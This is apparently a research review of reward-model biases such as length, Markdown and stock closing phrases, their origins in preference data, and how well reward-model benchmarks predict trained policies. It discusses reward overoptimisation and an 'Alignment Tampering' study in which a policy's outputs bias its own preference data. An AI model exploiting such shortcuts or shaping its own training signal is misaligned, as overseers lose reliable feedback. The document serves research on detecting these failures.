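In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) look for shortcuts in labelled text, using a method built for text classifiers. A language model reads examples without seeing their labels and proposes surface patterns, writing each as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. This makes it easy to count a pattern across a whole dataset. The researchers keep a pattern only if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking.

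Finding that a pattern is associated with a label in the data doesn't show that a trained model uses it, so researchers then edit the pattern out while preserving the meaning and measure whether the model's prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The language model BERT relied on nine of them and the related model RoBERTa on six. They also tested 13 words or phrases that were strongly associated with positive or negative labels in two sets of film reviews, but removing them had no significant effect on BERT's predictions.

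They also applied the first stages separately to each part of RewardBench 2, using its preferred and rejected answers. In the safety part, an apologetic refusal almost always predicted the label. Headers predicted it in the factuality part, and a teacherly opening predicted it in the mathematics part. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived.

Ravuru and Srivastava describe these patterns as known reward-model biases, but they did not test a reward model on them. The patterns are properties of the benchmark's answers, so they show which shortcuts could raise or lower a reward model's score, but not which ones it relies on. Some are reasonable signs of a good answer. For example, refusals tend to include an apology, and refusing a harmful request is often right.

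The two methods suit different features. A line of code can detect a closing phrase or count words or list items, and could measure the same features in a trained policy's output. It can't detect an invented quotation, which a description in ordinary words can capture.

### Bare code

Bare code is an answer that contains code with no explanation. A reward model that favoured such answers could teach a policy to stop explaining its work, while a bias against them could lead it to surround every line with commentary. A search found no direct measurements of how reward models score code-only answers. The code rewrites in reWordBench change the program, not the explanation around it.

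The nearest evidence comes from RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies style and correctness separately. It presents each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. For code, unit tests determine which answers are correct. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on a Skywork preference dataset. On RM-Bench's code questions, the model ranked the correct answer higher in 73.0% of pairs when that answer had the more elaborate style, but in only 29.1% when the wrong answer did.

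This model chose the more elaborate answer in 73% of pairs when that answer was right and 71% when it was wrong. When both answers had the same style, its accuracy was 52.2%, barely better than guessing. Style affected its choices far more than correctness did, and it tended to reject short answers. It is therefore unlikely to prefer bare code, though a short answer can still include some explanation.

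Other reward models may behave differently. Across all of RM-Bench's subjects, the Gemma-based model was right in 42.4% of the pairs where style favoured the wrong answer. *Patterning in Practice* reproduces a published figure of 86.5% for the newer Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. That model depends much less on elaborate style overall, but the figure is not specific to code.

Fein and colleagues found that four newer models penalise wordy mathematics answers, so newer models may also favour bare code. If the same penalty applies to programming, deleting the explanation would be an easy way to raise the score because it shortens the answer without changing the program. This inference is weak, since the penalty may apply only to padding or only to mathematics. The "Hope this helps!" result also shows that the leading Skywork model rewarded extra text after a Python answer, although a three-word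 addition is little evidence of how it would score a paragraph of explanation.

A preference about presentation, in either direction, may matter more for code than for subjects that reward models score accurately, because even a small preference can decide the ranking when a model can't separate better programs from worse ones. *Themis* (2026), which introduces a benchmark and a set of reward models for code, finds that most existing reward models do poorly on code that is unlike programming-contest solutions and largely fail to distinguish degrees of partial correctness.

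Bare code is sometimes what the user wants. Someone may ask for code only, request a completion inside an editor, or send the output to another program, where a sentence of explanation would cause an error. An experienced programmer who has forgotten a command may need only the command. But a beginner who asks why a loop never ends needs the reason as well as the corrected loop, and someone reviewing a risky database change needs to know what the code assumes.

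A direct test would therefore have to separate requests for code alone from requests for code with an explanation. It could take a correct answer with a useful explanation, delete the explanation, and compare each version with an incorrect program, as Fein and colleagues did with concise and wordy mathematics. If the user had asked only for code, a reward model would be right to rank correct bare code first. If the user had asked for an explanation, ranking an incorrect bare program above a correct explained one would be a bias that is hard to justify.

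## Where do these preferences come from?

Reward models learn most of these preferences from their training comparisons. Annotators share some of them. Others arise because a surface feature often accompanies a good answer, and a label records only which answer won.

### A mild imbalance in the labels

Length is the best-documented case. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three open preference datasets and found that the longer response was preferred somewhat more than half the time. They trained a reward model on each dataset, used it to score sets of eight responses to the same prompt, and correlated the scores with length.

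| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer response preferred | Reward model's accuracy | Score–length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long-form questions) | Human annotators | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack (technical questions) | Upvotes on Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD (conversation) | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

Only the WebGPT labels come from annotators hired to compare answers. In RLCD, a language model wrote the rejected response under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and no person chose between the responses. An imbalance in length can therefore arise even if nobody prefers long answers.

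A model trained to minimise prediction error can lower its loss by using even a weak cue. Suppose it cannot distinguish two WebGPT answers by quality. If it scores them equally, its average loss is 0.693. Scoring the longer answer 0.23 points higher gives that answer a predicted 55.7% chance of winning and reduces the average loss to 0.687. The gain is tiny, but it is available on almost every pair, and length is much easier to detect than a factual error.

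A 56% imbalance can produce a correlation of 0.72 because the correlation measures how much of the variation in scores goes with length, not how large that variation is. A reward model that had learned only a slight preference for length would show a correlation close to 1. Singhal and colleagues' training records fit this explanation. They tracked the score gap for each training pair and found that most gaps stayed near zero, so the models learned little from most of the data. Where the gap was large, the models usually favoured the longer answer, and this accounted for the overwhelming majority of their confident mistakes.

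### Copying a human preference or exaggerating it

Sometimes annotators do like these surface features. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy among the features that correlate with human preference labels. A reward model that favours agreement as often as people do is only copying them, but any preference for agreement beyond that is the model's own error.

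Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the labels in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork dataset, on which their four reward models were trained, with the choices that the reward models and a new group of people made on counterfactual pairs. Averaged over the five features, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices, but this understates the difference, because on average people leaned slightly against the features while the reward models leaned towards them.

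The average combines quite different cases:

- **Lists.** When only one answer in a training pair had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. People and reward models also chose lists about equally often on the counterfactual pairs, so the models copied a real preference.
- **Agreement.** The reward models chose agreeable answers slightly less often than people did, so they did not exaggerate this preference either.
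- **Jargon.** Annotators chose the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the training pairs where only one answer had it. On the counterfactual pairs the reward models stayed fairly close to that rate, while people chose jargon far less often. Jargon in ordinary answers may accompany real expertise, and the reward models seem to have learned that association. The counterfactual pairs removed the expertise and left the jargon.
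- **Length and vagueness.** Both features had about the same correlation with the training labels as with the new human votes, and people voted against both. The reward models nevertheless favoured both.

The last case is the hardest to attribute to annotators' tastes, since the labels apparently did not favour long or vague answers. The evidence comes from only one sample of one dataset, and simple rules or a language model identified the features. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test confident wording, so their data do not show whether the penalty for hedging that Fein and colleagues measured reflects a human preference or exaggerates one.

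### Different rewards can fit the same comparisons

A reward model can also acquire a preference that no annotator holds, because many scoring rules predict the same labels. Suppose that in every training pair the preferred answer explains four steps in 400 words, and the rejected answer explains two steps in 200 words. A rule that gives one point per step scores the preferred answer 2 points higher. So does a rule that gives one point per hundred words, and so does one that gives half a point per step plus half a point per hundred words. All three rules have the same loss on these pairs, and adding more pairs of the same kind would not change that.

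The step-counting, word-counting and mixed rules disagree when the longer answer is less thorough. Suppose a concise answer gives three steps in 200 words and a padded answer gives two steps in 400 words. The step-counting rule favours the concise answer by 3 to 2. The word-counting rule, which scores in hundreds of words, favours the padded answer by 4 to 2, and the mixed rule, which averages the two scores, favours it by 3 to 2.5. Only training pairs of this kind can show which rule matches the annotators' reasons. Without them, the outcome depends on which rule is easiest for the network to learn.

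Held-out comparisons from the same source don't expose the problem, because they contain the same correlations between features. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) documents this in simulated control tasks. Its reward models did well on held-out comparisons, but the policies optimised against them performed poorly, and the reward models scored those policies higher than better ones trained on the true reward. Larger datasets did not reliably help.

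### Why more data from the same source may not help

In the example above, thoroughness and length are perfectly correlated. In real data, one sometimes rises without the other, so a single set of weights fits best. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that this best fit usually still gives some weight to surface features.

The proof assumes a log-linear policy, which scores each response by a weighted sum of its features and gives it a probability proportional to the exponential of that score. Some features are causal, meaning that they determine how good the response is. The others are spurious, meaning that they may correlate with the labels but changing them would not change people's preferences. Training such a policy with DPO amounts to fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the differences in features between preferred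 and rejected responses. The proof also assumes that the score differences stay small enough for the sigmoid σ to be nearly linear.

Under these assumptions a spurious feature can gain weight in two ways. Preferred responses may have more of it on average, or it may be correlated with a causal feature across pairs. With one causal feature, thoroughness (T), and one spurious feature, length (L), the solution reduces to

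weight on length = k · (μ_L − ρ · μ_T).

Here μ_T and μ_L are the average amounts by which preferred responses exceed rejected ones in thoroughness and length, ρ measures how strongly the two differences are associated, and k is a positive constant. Each feature is scaled so that its average squared difference is 1.

Let μ_T be 0.4 and ρ be 0.5. If μ_L is 0.3, the bracket equals 0.1 and the model rewards length. If μ_L is 0.2, the bracket is zero and the model ignores length. If μ_L is 0, the bracket is −0.2 and the model penalises length.

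The value of 0.2 matters because it is what μ_L would be if annotators cared only about thoroughness, and length rose in proportion to thoroughness apart from random variation. In the theorem, the weight is "generically" nonzero, which treats exact cancellations as infinitely unlikely, but this one occurs in a very well-behaved dataset. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the work, claims that spurious features gain weight even when the labels match true quality perfectly, but the example shows that a correlation between length and quality isn't enough by itself to make a model reward length.

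However, a small departure from the ideal is enough for the model to reward length. Annotators may somewhat like length itself, or the model may estimate thoroughness imprecisely. Suppose its estimate contains as much random error as real information. With the same numbers and μ_L at 0.2, the best fit gives length two-thirds as much weight as the estimate of thoroughness, even though the annotators ignored length entirely. Real reward models seem likely to acquire a length bias this way, because they can detect length far more reliably than quality.

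The formula also helps interpret an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from each dataset until longer and shorter responses won equally often, which makes μ_L zero. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack. The formula predicts these slightly negative values if longer answers tend to be more thorough, because the best fit then gives length a negative weight to account for their winning only half the time. But on RLCD the correlation barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62, which this two-feature formula does not explain. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) warns more generally that cancelling the average difference in a style feature leaves its correlation with content in place.

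A second theorem from Moya and colleagues covers performance on new data where the spurious features behave differently. It splits the drop in performance into an estimation error, which shrinks as the training set grows, and an error caused by the change in the data, which does not. The weight on spurious features does no harm as long as the old correlation holds.

Their experiments show the same pattern outside the simple model. A small neural network judged only about 25% of pairs correctly when the training correlation was reversed, and its accuracy stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to recommend hotels, on data in which irrelevant details such as building age correlated almost perfectly with a hotel's true value. It chose correctly 92% of the time when the correlation held, 74% when it disappeared and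 64% when it reversed. These correlations are much stronger than the imbalances in real preference data, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary reward models.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of methods that target this cause. One family changes the training objective, and the other changes the training examples, for instance by adding pairs of equally good responses or reweighting existing pairs.

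### When the policy supplies the correlation

Developers often build preference data from the policy's own responses, so the policy's habits determine which features appear together in the data. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested what happens when a policy's better answers also carry an irrelevant marker. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained "can you", about half of its answers were helpful and safe and repeatedly mentioned "AI", while the rest were unhelpful and harmful and did not mention it.

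GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. In 41.2% of the pairs only the preferred answer contained the keyword, and in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. Human annotators produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%. When two answers differed in little besides the keyword, GPT-4.1 chose the one without it 79.4% of the time, so it did not favour the keyword itself.

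The reward model trained on these pairs had the opposite preference, scoring the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of matched pairs. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised the share containing the keyword from 20% to 60%, and training with PPO raised it from 19% to 100%.

Using a less biased reward model did not solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-n selection with four leading reward models that other groups had trained on other data. All four preferred the keyword-free version in matched pairs, so a counterfactual test would have found no bias towards the keyword. The keyword still became more common as n grew, because the reward models scored quality correctly and the answers that contained the keyword were better. A developer who tested only the reward model would miss this, and would need to examine what the policy writes.

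A biased reward model can also raise the keyword rate when the policy starts without the bias. The researchers took two policies whose answers had no link between quality and the keyword, and trained them against reward models fitted to the tampered pairs. The keyword rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% for one policy and from 11.0% to 15.0% for the other. These increases are much smaller than in the main experiment, where both the policy and the reward model favoured the keyword.

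The main experiment is artificial, since an answer that tells the user to do something dangerous is easy to reject. Hahm and colleagues therefore trained another policy whose keyword answers were only slightly better than the rest. Best-of-16 selection still raised the keyword rate from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds of answer were about equally good, the rate did not rise. Mixing 5% tampered pairs into an ordinary preference dataset led to about as much amplification as using the fully tampered set.

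Researchers deliberately linked quality to a marker in all these policies, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a link emerges in normal training. A link with an ordinary surface feature seems more likely than one with an arbitrary keyword, since a policy's more careful answers may well also be longer or more heavily formatted.

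## What do reward-model benchmarks measure, and how well do they predict the trained policy?

Reward-model benchmarks are meant to let developers predict what a policy will learn from a reward model without training the policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 such training runs, each of which took two days on 16 processors. Testing a typical reward model on the benchmark took about eight minutes. Even a rough prediction would save a lot of work, and how well a benchmark can predict the policy depends on what its test pairs contain.

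### RewardBench and its shortcuts

Developers used to test reward models on comparisons left over from earlier training projects. Annotators disagreed about these so often that accuracy could not rise much above 60–70%. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench to avoid this problem. It contains 2,985 pairs in which one answer is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other, so a good reward model could in principle rank every pair correctly.

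The chat pairs mostly compare an answer from a strong language model with one from a weak model, for instance GPT-4 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. A harder chat set includes rejected answers that read well but respond to a slightly different question. The safety pairs test whether a reward model favours refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. The reasoning pairs compare working code with buggy code, and human-written solutions to mathematics problems with a language model's incorrect ones. The best model in the original paper scored 89.0%, and by early 2025 the top models exceeded 95%.

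The two answers usually differ in other ways besides the checkable reason. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *RM-Bench* that when one answer comes from a strong model and the other from a weak one, a reward model can do well by recognising the strong model's style. The mathematics pairs allow an even simpler shortcut because the two answers are formatted differently, which Wu and colleagues exposed by swapping the formats.

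Length is another shortcut in the same pairs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human-written solutions average 219 tokens (word fragments), while the machine-written ones average 407. A reward model could therefore gain accuracy on these RewardBench pairs just by preferring shorter mathematics answers. Fein and colleagues found this kind of preference in four newer reward models.

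*RewardMATH*, a 2024 benchmark, removes much of this difference. It compares a correct solution rewritten by GPT-4 with nine incorrect ones from language models. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, reports that most reward models score about 30% or lower on RewardMATH but above 95% on RewardBench, and that style may partly explain the higher scores. The drop looks larger than it is because the correct solution must now beat all nine incorrect ones. A reward model that won each comparison 87% of the time, independently of the others, would win all nine only about 30% of the time.

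### RewardBench 2

For RewardBench 2, published in June 2025, Malik and colleagues replaced most of the old prompts. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users, and the researchers checked that none overlapped with twenty widely used tests of language models. A prompt normally comes with one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

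The six parts use different checks. Short programs verify whether an answer obeys a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". Two language models must agree on which answers are factually accurate. The researchers checked every mathematics item by hand. The part called Ties asks questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

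Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Some of this drop comes from the format, since a model that ranks the correct response above any one wrong response 90% of the time would rank it above all three in 73% of cases, if the comparisons were independent. The highest published score was 77.2%, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used as an LLM judge, and the best model that outputs a score reached 76.7%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, in which Wang and colleagues later found a preference for triple spaces, has since led the leaderboard.

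The new benchmark draws its answers from 20 language models, so no single model's style marks the correct answer throughout. This matters because Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built on. They also took all four answers to each precise-instruction prompt from the same model, so that differences in general quality would not reveal the correct answer. This may be why Ravuru and Srivastava found no shortcuts in that part of the benchmark.

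Some of the wrong factual answers come from models that the researchers had told to make subtle mistakes, and others are ordinary errors. Reward models were worse at detecting the ordinary errors, which suggests that they can partly recognise planted ones. Because a policy in training makes ordinary errors, scores that include planted ones may overstate how well a reward model will detect the policy's mistakes.

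### One RM-Bench item, nine comparisons

RM-Bench deliberately varies length and layout independently of correctness. They also vary in RewardBench 2, but not independently of correctness. One RM-Bench prompt asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The short correct answer describes a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. The short wrong answer is identical except that it names quantum entanglement instead. Each answer also has two detailed versions, one in plain text and one with Markdown headings and bold type. Pairing each of the three correct versions with each of the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons.

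Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points for naming the right concept, 0.4 for detail and 0.4 for Markdown. The table shows the correct answer's lead in each comparison.

| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, short** | +0.5 (Normal) | +0.1 (Hard) | −0.3 (Hard) |
| **Correct, detailed** | +0.9 (Easy) | +0.5 (Normal) | +0.1 (Hard) |
| **Correct, Markdown** | +1.3 (Easy) | +0.9 (Easy) | +0.5 (Normal) |

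In the Normal comparisons, both answers have the same style. The correct answer is more elaborate in the Easy comparisons, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the Hard ones. This hypothetical model gets eight of the nine comparisons right and fails only when the wrong answer is heavily formatted and the correct one is short.

URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a real model, did worse on a similar item. It gave the correct answer 4.48 and a version with one word changed to make it wrong 4.47. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that 0.01 lead corresponds to a predicted 50.2% of annotators choosing the correct answer. Adding a closing remark about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, above the correct answer's.

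RM-Bench applies the same scheme to about 1,300 prompts on chat, safety, mathematics and code. GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the wrong answer for most prompts, so those pairs don't contrast a strong model with a weak one. Four results from 2024 show why the three splits need to be read together.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
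| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM (Qwen2, 7B) | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average score but opposite biases. BTRM gives higher scores to elaborate answers, so it does well on Easy pairs and badly on Hard ones. SOLAR is more accurate when the correct answer is the plainer one, which suggests a bias towards plain or short text. It has the best Hard score of the twenty models in the published ranking, but a developer who chose it for that reason would still get a biased model. A model with neither bias would score about the same on all three splits.

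*Patterning in Practice* reports a much higher score on Hard pairs for a newer Skywork model, so the 2024 leader's 46.6% is out of date. Even the Normal split does not fully control for length. In its chat part, the detailed wrong answers are about 16% longer than the detailed correct ones, so a reward model that prefers longer answers loses some accuracy there too.

### What no pair varies

RM-Bench can reveal a preference for length or Markdown, because its pairs vary in both, but not a preference for a closing phrase. Suppose the imaginary reward model also gives 0.9 points for ending with "Hope this helps!", about what Wang and colleagues measured on Python answers. If none of the six answers about the cat ends this way, every lead in the table stays the same, and so does the model's RM-Bench score. But if the phrase is added to the short wrong answer, that answer earns 0.9 points, while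 the short correct answer earns 0.5.

Benchmarks miss a bias toward a closing phrase or triple spaces between words because their test answers do not vary in these features, or vary too rarely to affect the score. The spacing test by Wu and colleagues does not measure a preference for triple spaces, because it adds spaces to both answers alike. A tester could easily add a closing phrase as a fourth RM-Bench style, but would first have to suspect that reward models favour it.

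Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark, RM-Bench, covers only two kinds of bias. They report, without giving figures, that one reward model from the Allen Institute's Tulu 2.5 series significantly preferred code with no accompanying explanation, a preference that RM-Bench does not measure. They also suspect that reward models may favour stock phrases such as "think step by step".

Most RewardBench 2 prompts have a checkable answer, but everyday requests often do not. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of everyday requests, with more than 18,000 pairs across 49 kinds of situation, from translation to emotional support. Fourteen language models wrote the answers to real users' prompts, and GPT-4 scored each answer out of five. In a sample of 200 pairs, people agreed with GPT-4 about three-quarters of the time.

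RMB can also miss biases that a reward model shares with the labeller, GPT-4. If GPT-4 favours a feature that people do not, a reward model with the same bias gains accuracy on the benchmark. GPT-4o ranked first on RMB, which is consistent with this problem but could equally reflect its ability. Zhou and colleagues balanced the pairs by score gap and favoured pairs from different source models, but neither step controls for length or layout.

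The choice of benchmark can also reverse a ranking. On RewardBench 2, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter Gemma-based model scored 75.8% and its 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model scored 73.1%. On RMB, the smaller model scored higher, 69.3% to 60.2%.

Preference Proxy Evaluations, which Evan Frick and others published in 2024, tests both correctness and agreement with human preferences. According to Malik and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, the correctness prompts come from existing tests, while the preference prompts are new ones from users. The benchmark's developers also examined how reward models perform when used for RLHF.

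### Have reward models been fitted to the tests?

RewardBench took its prompts and answers from public datasets, and its own pairs are public too. A developer who assembles training data from similar sources may include test material without noticing, which is contamination in the strict sense. A developer may also try several training mixtures and keep the one with the best benchmark score. This fits the reward model to the test even if the training data contains no test pairs.

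Three findings suggest that one or both may have happened. The top models' accuracy on RewardBench fell when Wu and colleagues rewrote the pairs without changing which answer was better. The leading models on RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two benchmarks were less correlated for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves, which they interpret as a possible sign that developers had fitted their models to the first version.

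None of these findings demonstrates contamination. A reward model that has never seen a test pair may still be sensitive to paraphrase, and the four-answer format accounts for part of the lower scores on RewardBench 2. The weaker correlation can also be explained without contamination, because strong models have similar scores and correlations within a narrow range tend to be low. Finding test pairs in a training set would be stronger evidence, as would a fall in accuracy on new pairs collected in exactly the same way as the old ones. Wu and colleagues point out that researchers have run the second test on other benchmarks, including one of grade-school mathematics, and that many leading models did worse on the new questions.

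Tuning to the benchmark is more plausible than leakage. Malik and colleagues say the Skywork preference data was selected from existing datasets to produce reward models that score very highly on existing benchmarks. New prompts help with both problems, but only temporarily. RewardBench 2's prompts, for example, have been public since 2025, so anyone building a training set could include them.

### The evidence that scores predict policies

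The largest study, by Malik and colleagues, supports the benchmarks. It used each of 113 reward models to pick one of 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that had not yet been through preference training. The average quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. Scores on individual parts of the benchmark also matched results on tests of related skills, and the mathematics part predicted results in mathematics and coding particularly well.

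The correlation may be lower than 0.87 for the stronger policies that developers care about most. The researchers chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that it mattered little which answer the reward model picked. The correlation shows that the benchmark predicts which reward models select correct answers, but it is weak evidence about the verbal habits they also select, because six of the seven tests check for a correct answer, working code or obedience to an instruction. If a reward model had picked answers that all ended with "Hope this helps!", the results on these tests would barely have changed.

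Zhou and colleagues also used best-of-n selection to validate RMB. A reward model's rank on RMB correlated positively with the quality of the answers it selected on outside tests, and more strongly than its rank on RewardBench did. The correlation was higher when RMB required the reward model to pick the best of several answers.

Liu and colleagues used four existing policies, which started from the same language model and were optimised by PPO with the same settings, each against a different reward model. Across tests of mathematics, code and safety, RM-Bench accuracy correlated with policy performance at 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The published p-values (0.07 and 0.51) match a sample of about twelve points, which would be four policies in three subjects. With so few points, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, and the gap between them could easily be chance.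 Liu and colleagues also used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code. They give reasons, but such choices make it easier to find a correlation.

They also ran the test that bears most directly on surface features, because it compares a preference in the reward model with the same habit in the policy. Arena-Hard-Auto, which compares chatbots' answers, has a version that adjusts for length and Markdown. The adjustment lowers a policy's score more when the policy owes much of its success to these features. Policies whose reward models had higher Hard accuracy on RM-Bench's chat questions lost less. However, the test covers only four policies and the two features that RM-Bench already varies.

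### When a better score does not give a better policy

Malik and colleagues, who found the correlation of 0.87, found no such pattern when they trained policies with PPO. The table shows six of the 17 reward models they used. The two columns on the right use different tests, so figures are comparable only within a column. Before training, the policy scored 54.1 on the tests in the last column.

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
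|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The benchmark identifies very bad reward models. The one with reversed labels scored far below chance and seriously damaged the policy. Above about 50 points, however, the score does not help predict the policy's performance. Nine reward models came from the same family as the policy and had training prompts like those used in PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but their policies all finished between 59.5 and 60.7. Of the nine, the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score produced the best policy.

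The reward model in the last row of the table had the highest benchmark score of the 17 and chose the best answers in best-of-16, yet it improved the PPO policy by only 0.4 points. The reward model in the first row was trained on the same preference data, with the same learning rate and number of passes, and improved the policy by 6.3 points. The main difference is the language model each started from. Both descend from the same Llama base model, but the reward model in the first row started from the model that PPO was training.

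The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result across a wide range of reward models is of little help to a developer choosing among good ones. Calculated from the published results, it is about 0.7 across all 17 reward models, but about −0.7 without the three poor ones that the researchers included for contrast. The negative figure should not be taken as a general rule, because the researchers deliberately included strong but mismatched reward models.

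Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, examined the question in a more controlled setting. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, each with a different share of the labels flipped. They then let each model in turn play the part of true human judgement and treated the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination they calculated how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

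The measure divides the gain in true reward from training on the substitute by the gain from training on the true judge, with both gains measured from the true reward at the start.

Accuracy on RewardBench correlated with this fraction at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, but policies still varied considerably when their reward models had similar accuracy. Accuracy on a given subject also predicted PPO results in that subject poorly. For mathematics, the rank correlation was 0.61 with best-of-n but only 0.15 with PPO. These reward models differed mainly in the amount of label noise, so the study probably overstates how informative accuracy is among models from different developers.

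A reward model can score lower on RewardBench and still lead to better answers. Wu and colleagues trained one reward model in the ordinary way and another to give paraphrases similar scores. The second was 2 to 6 points less accurate on every section of RewardBench. But when each model chose among 64 answers, or selected answers for further training, a language model acting as judge consistently preferred the results from the second.

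### How the choice of test answers changes the prediction

Kim and colleagues asked which kinds of test pair predict overoptimisation. They used each of 14 leading reward models for mathematics to select from up to 1,024 answers per problem. As selection became stricter, they recorded the reward model's score and the true accuracy of the chosen answers. Their measure of overoptimisation, γ, is the area between these two curves divided by the area under the true-accuracy curve. A γ of zero means the score tracked accuracy perfectly. Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 answers per reward model, so a benchmark that predicts it and needs less computation would be useful.

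They then built 16 small benchmarks from the same 500 problems, changing only where the answers came from, how many there were, and how the score was calculated. The table shows how well six of these benchmarks predicted γ for two policies. The figures are r², the square of the correlation, so Malik and colleagues' 0.87 would appear here as 0.76.

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | r², MetaMath policy | r², Llama 3 policy |
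|---|---|---|---|
| One, by a human (as in RewardBench) | One, by an early GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The same one, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, by an early GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| The same one, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One in three styles (as in RM-Bench) | One in three styles | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| One in three styles | Three, from random models | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

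RewardBench's mathematics design predicted almost nothing about the trained policy. Rewriting the human solution in a machine's style improved the prediction a little, and drawing the wrong answers from many models improved it far more. This is probably because wrong answers from a single source share its quirks, so a reward model can reject them all for the same superficial reason. When the wrong answers come from many models, no single quirk distinguishes them from the correct solution.

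RM-Bench's design predicted the policy's accuracy in mathematics better than RewardBench's did, but worse than varied answers did. This does not make it a bad test of style bias, because a policy can add Markdown without becoming less accurate in mathematics. Rewriting one answer in three styles is a good way to find out whether a reward model favours headings, but a poor way to sample the mistakes that a policy will make.

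Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a design just because it predicts γ best. One design predicted γ with an r² close to 0.9 but PPO results with an r² of only 0.74, while another exceeded 0.83 on PPO results. With 16 designs and 14 reward models, some of these differences may be due to chance. The advantage of varied answers partly carried over to other subjects, where they tested nine reward models with best-of-16. Their design beat both older benchmarks on code. On safety, it ranked the reward models better than either, although the relationship was loose, and RM-Bench's safety scores correlated negatively with the results.

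### Why selection and training can disagree

These findings are compatible because selecting an answer requires different things of a reward model than training a policy does. In best-of-16, every candidate comes from the unchanged policy, and the reward model only has to recognise a good one, which is much the same task as in a benchmark. In PPO, the size of each score difference matters, and the policy changes, so the reward model must score answers that the original policy would rarely have written.

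Wen and colleagues found evidence for this by varying the quality of the test answers. Accuracy on pairs of middling and poor answers best predicted best-of-n results, while accuracy on pairs of excellent and middling answers best predicted PPO results. PPO moves the policy towards high-scoring answers, so the reward model's ability to tell excellent answers from middling ones matters more. A benchmark whose wrong answers are plainly bad mostly tests a distinction that soon becomes less relevant during training.

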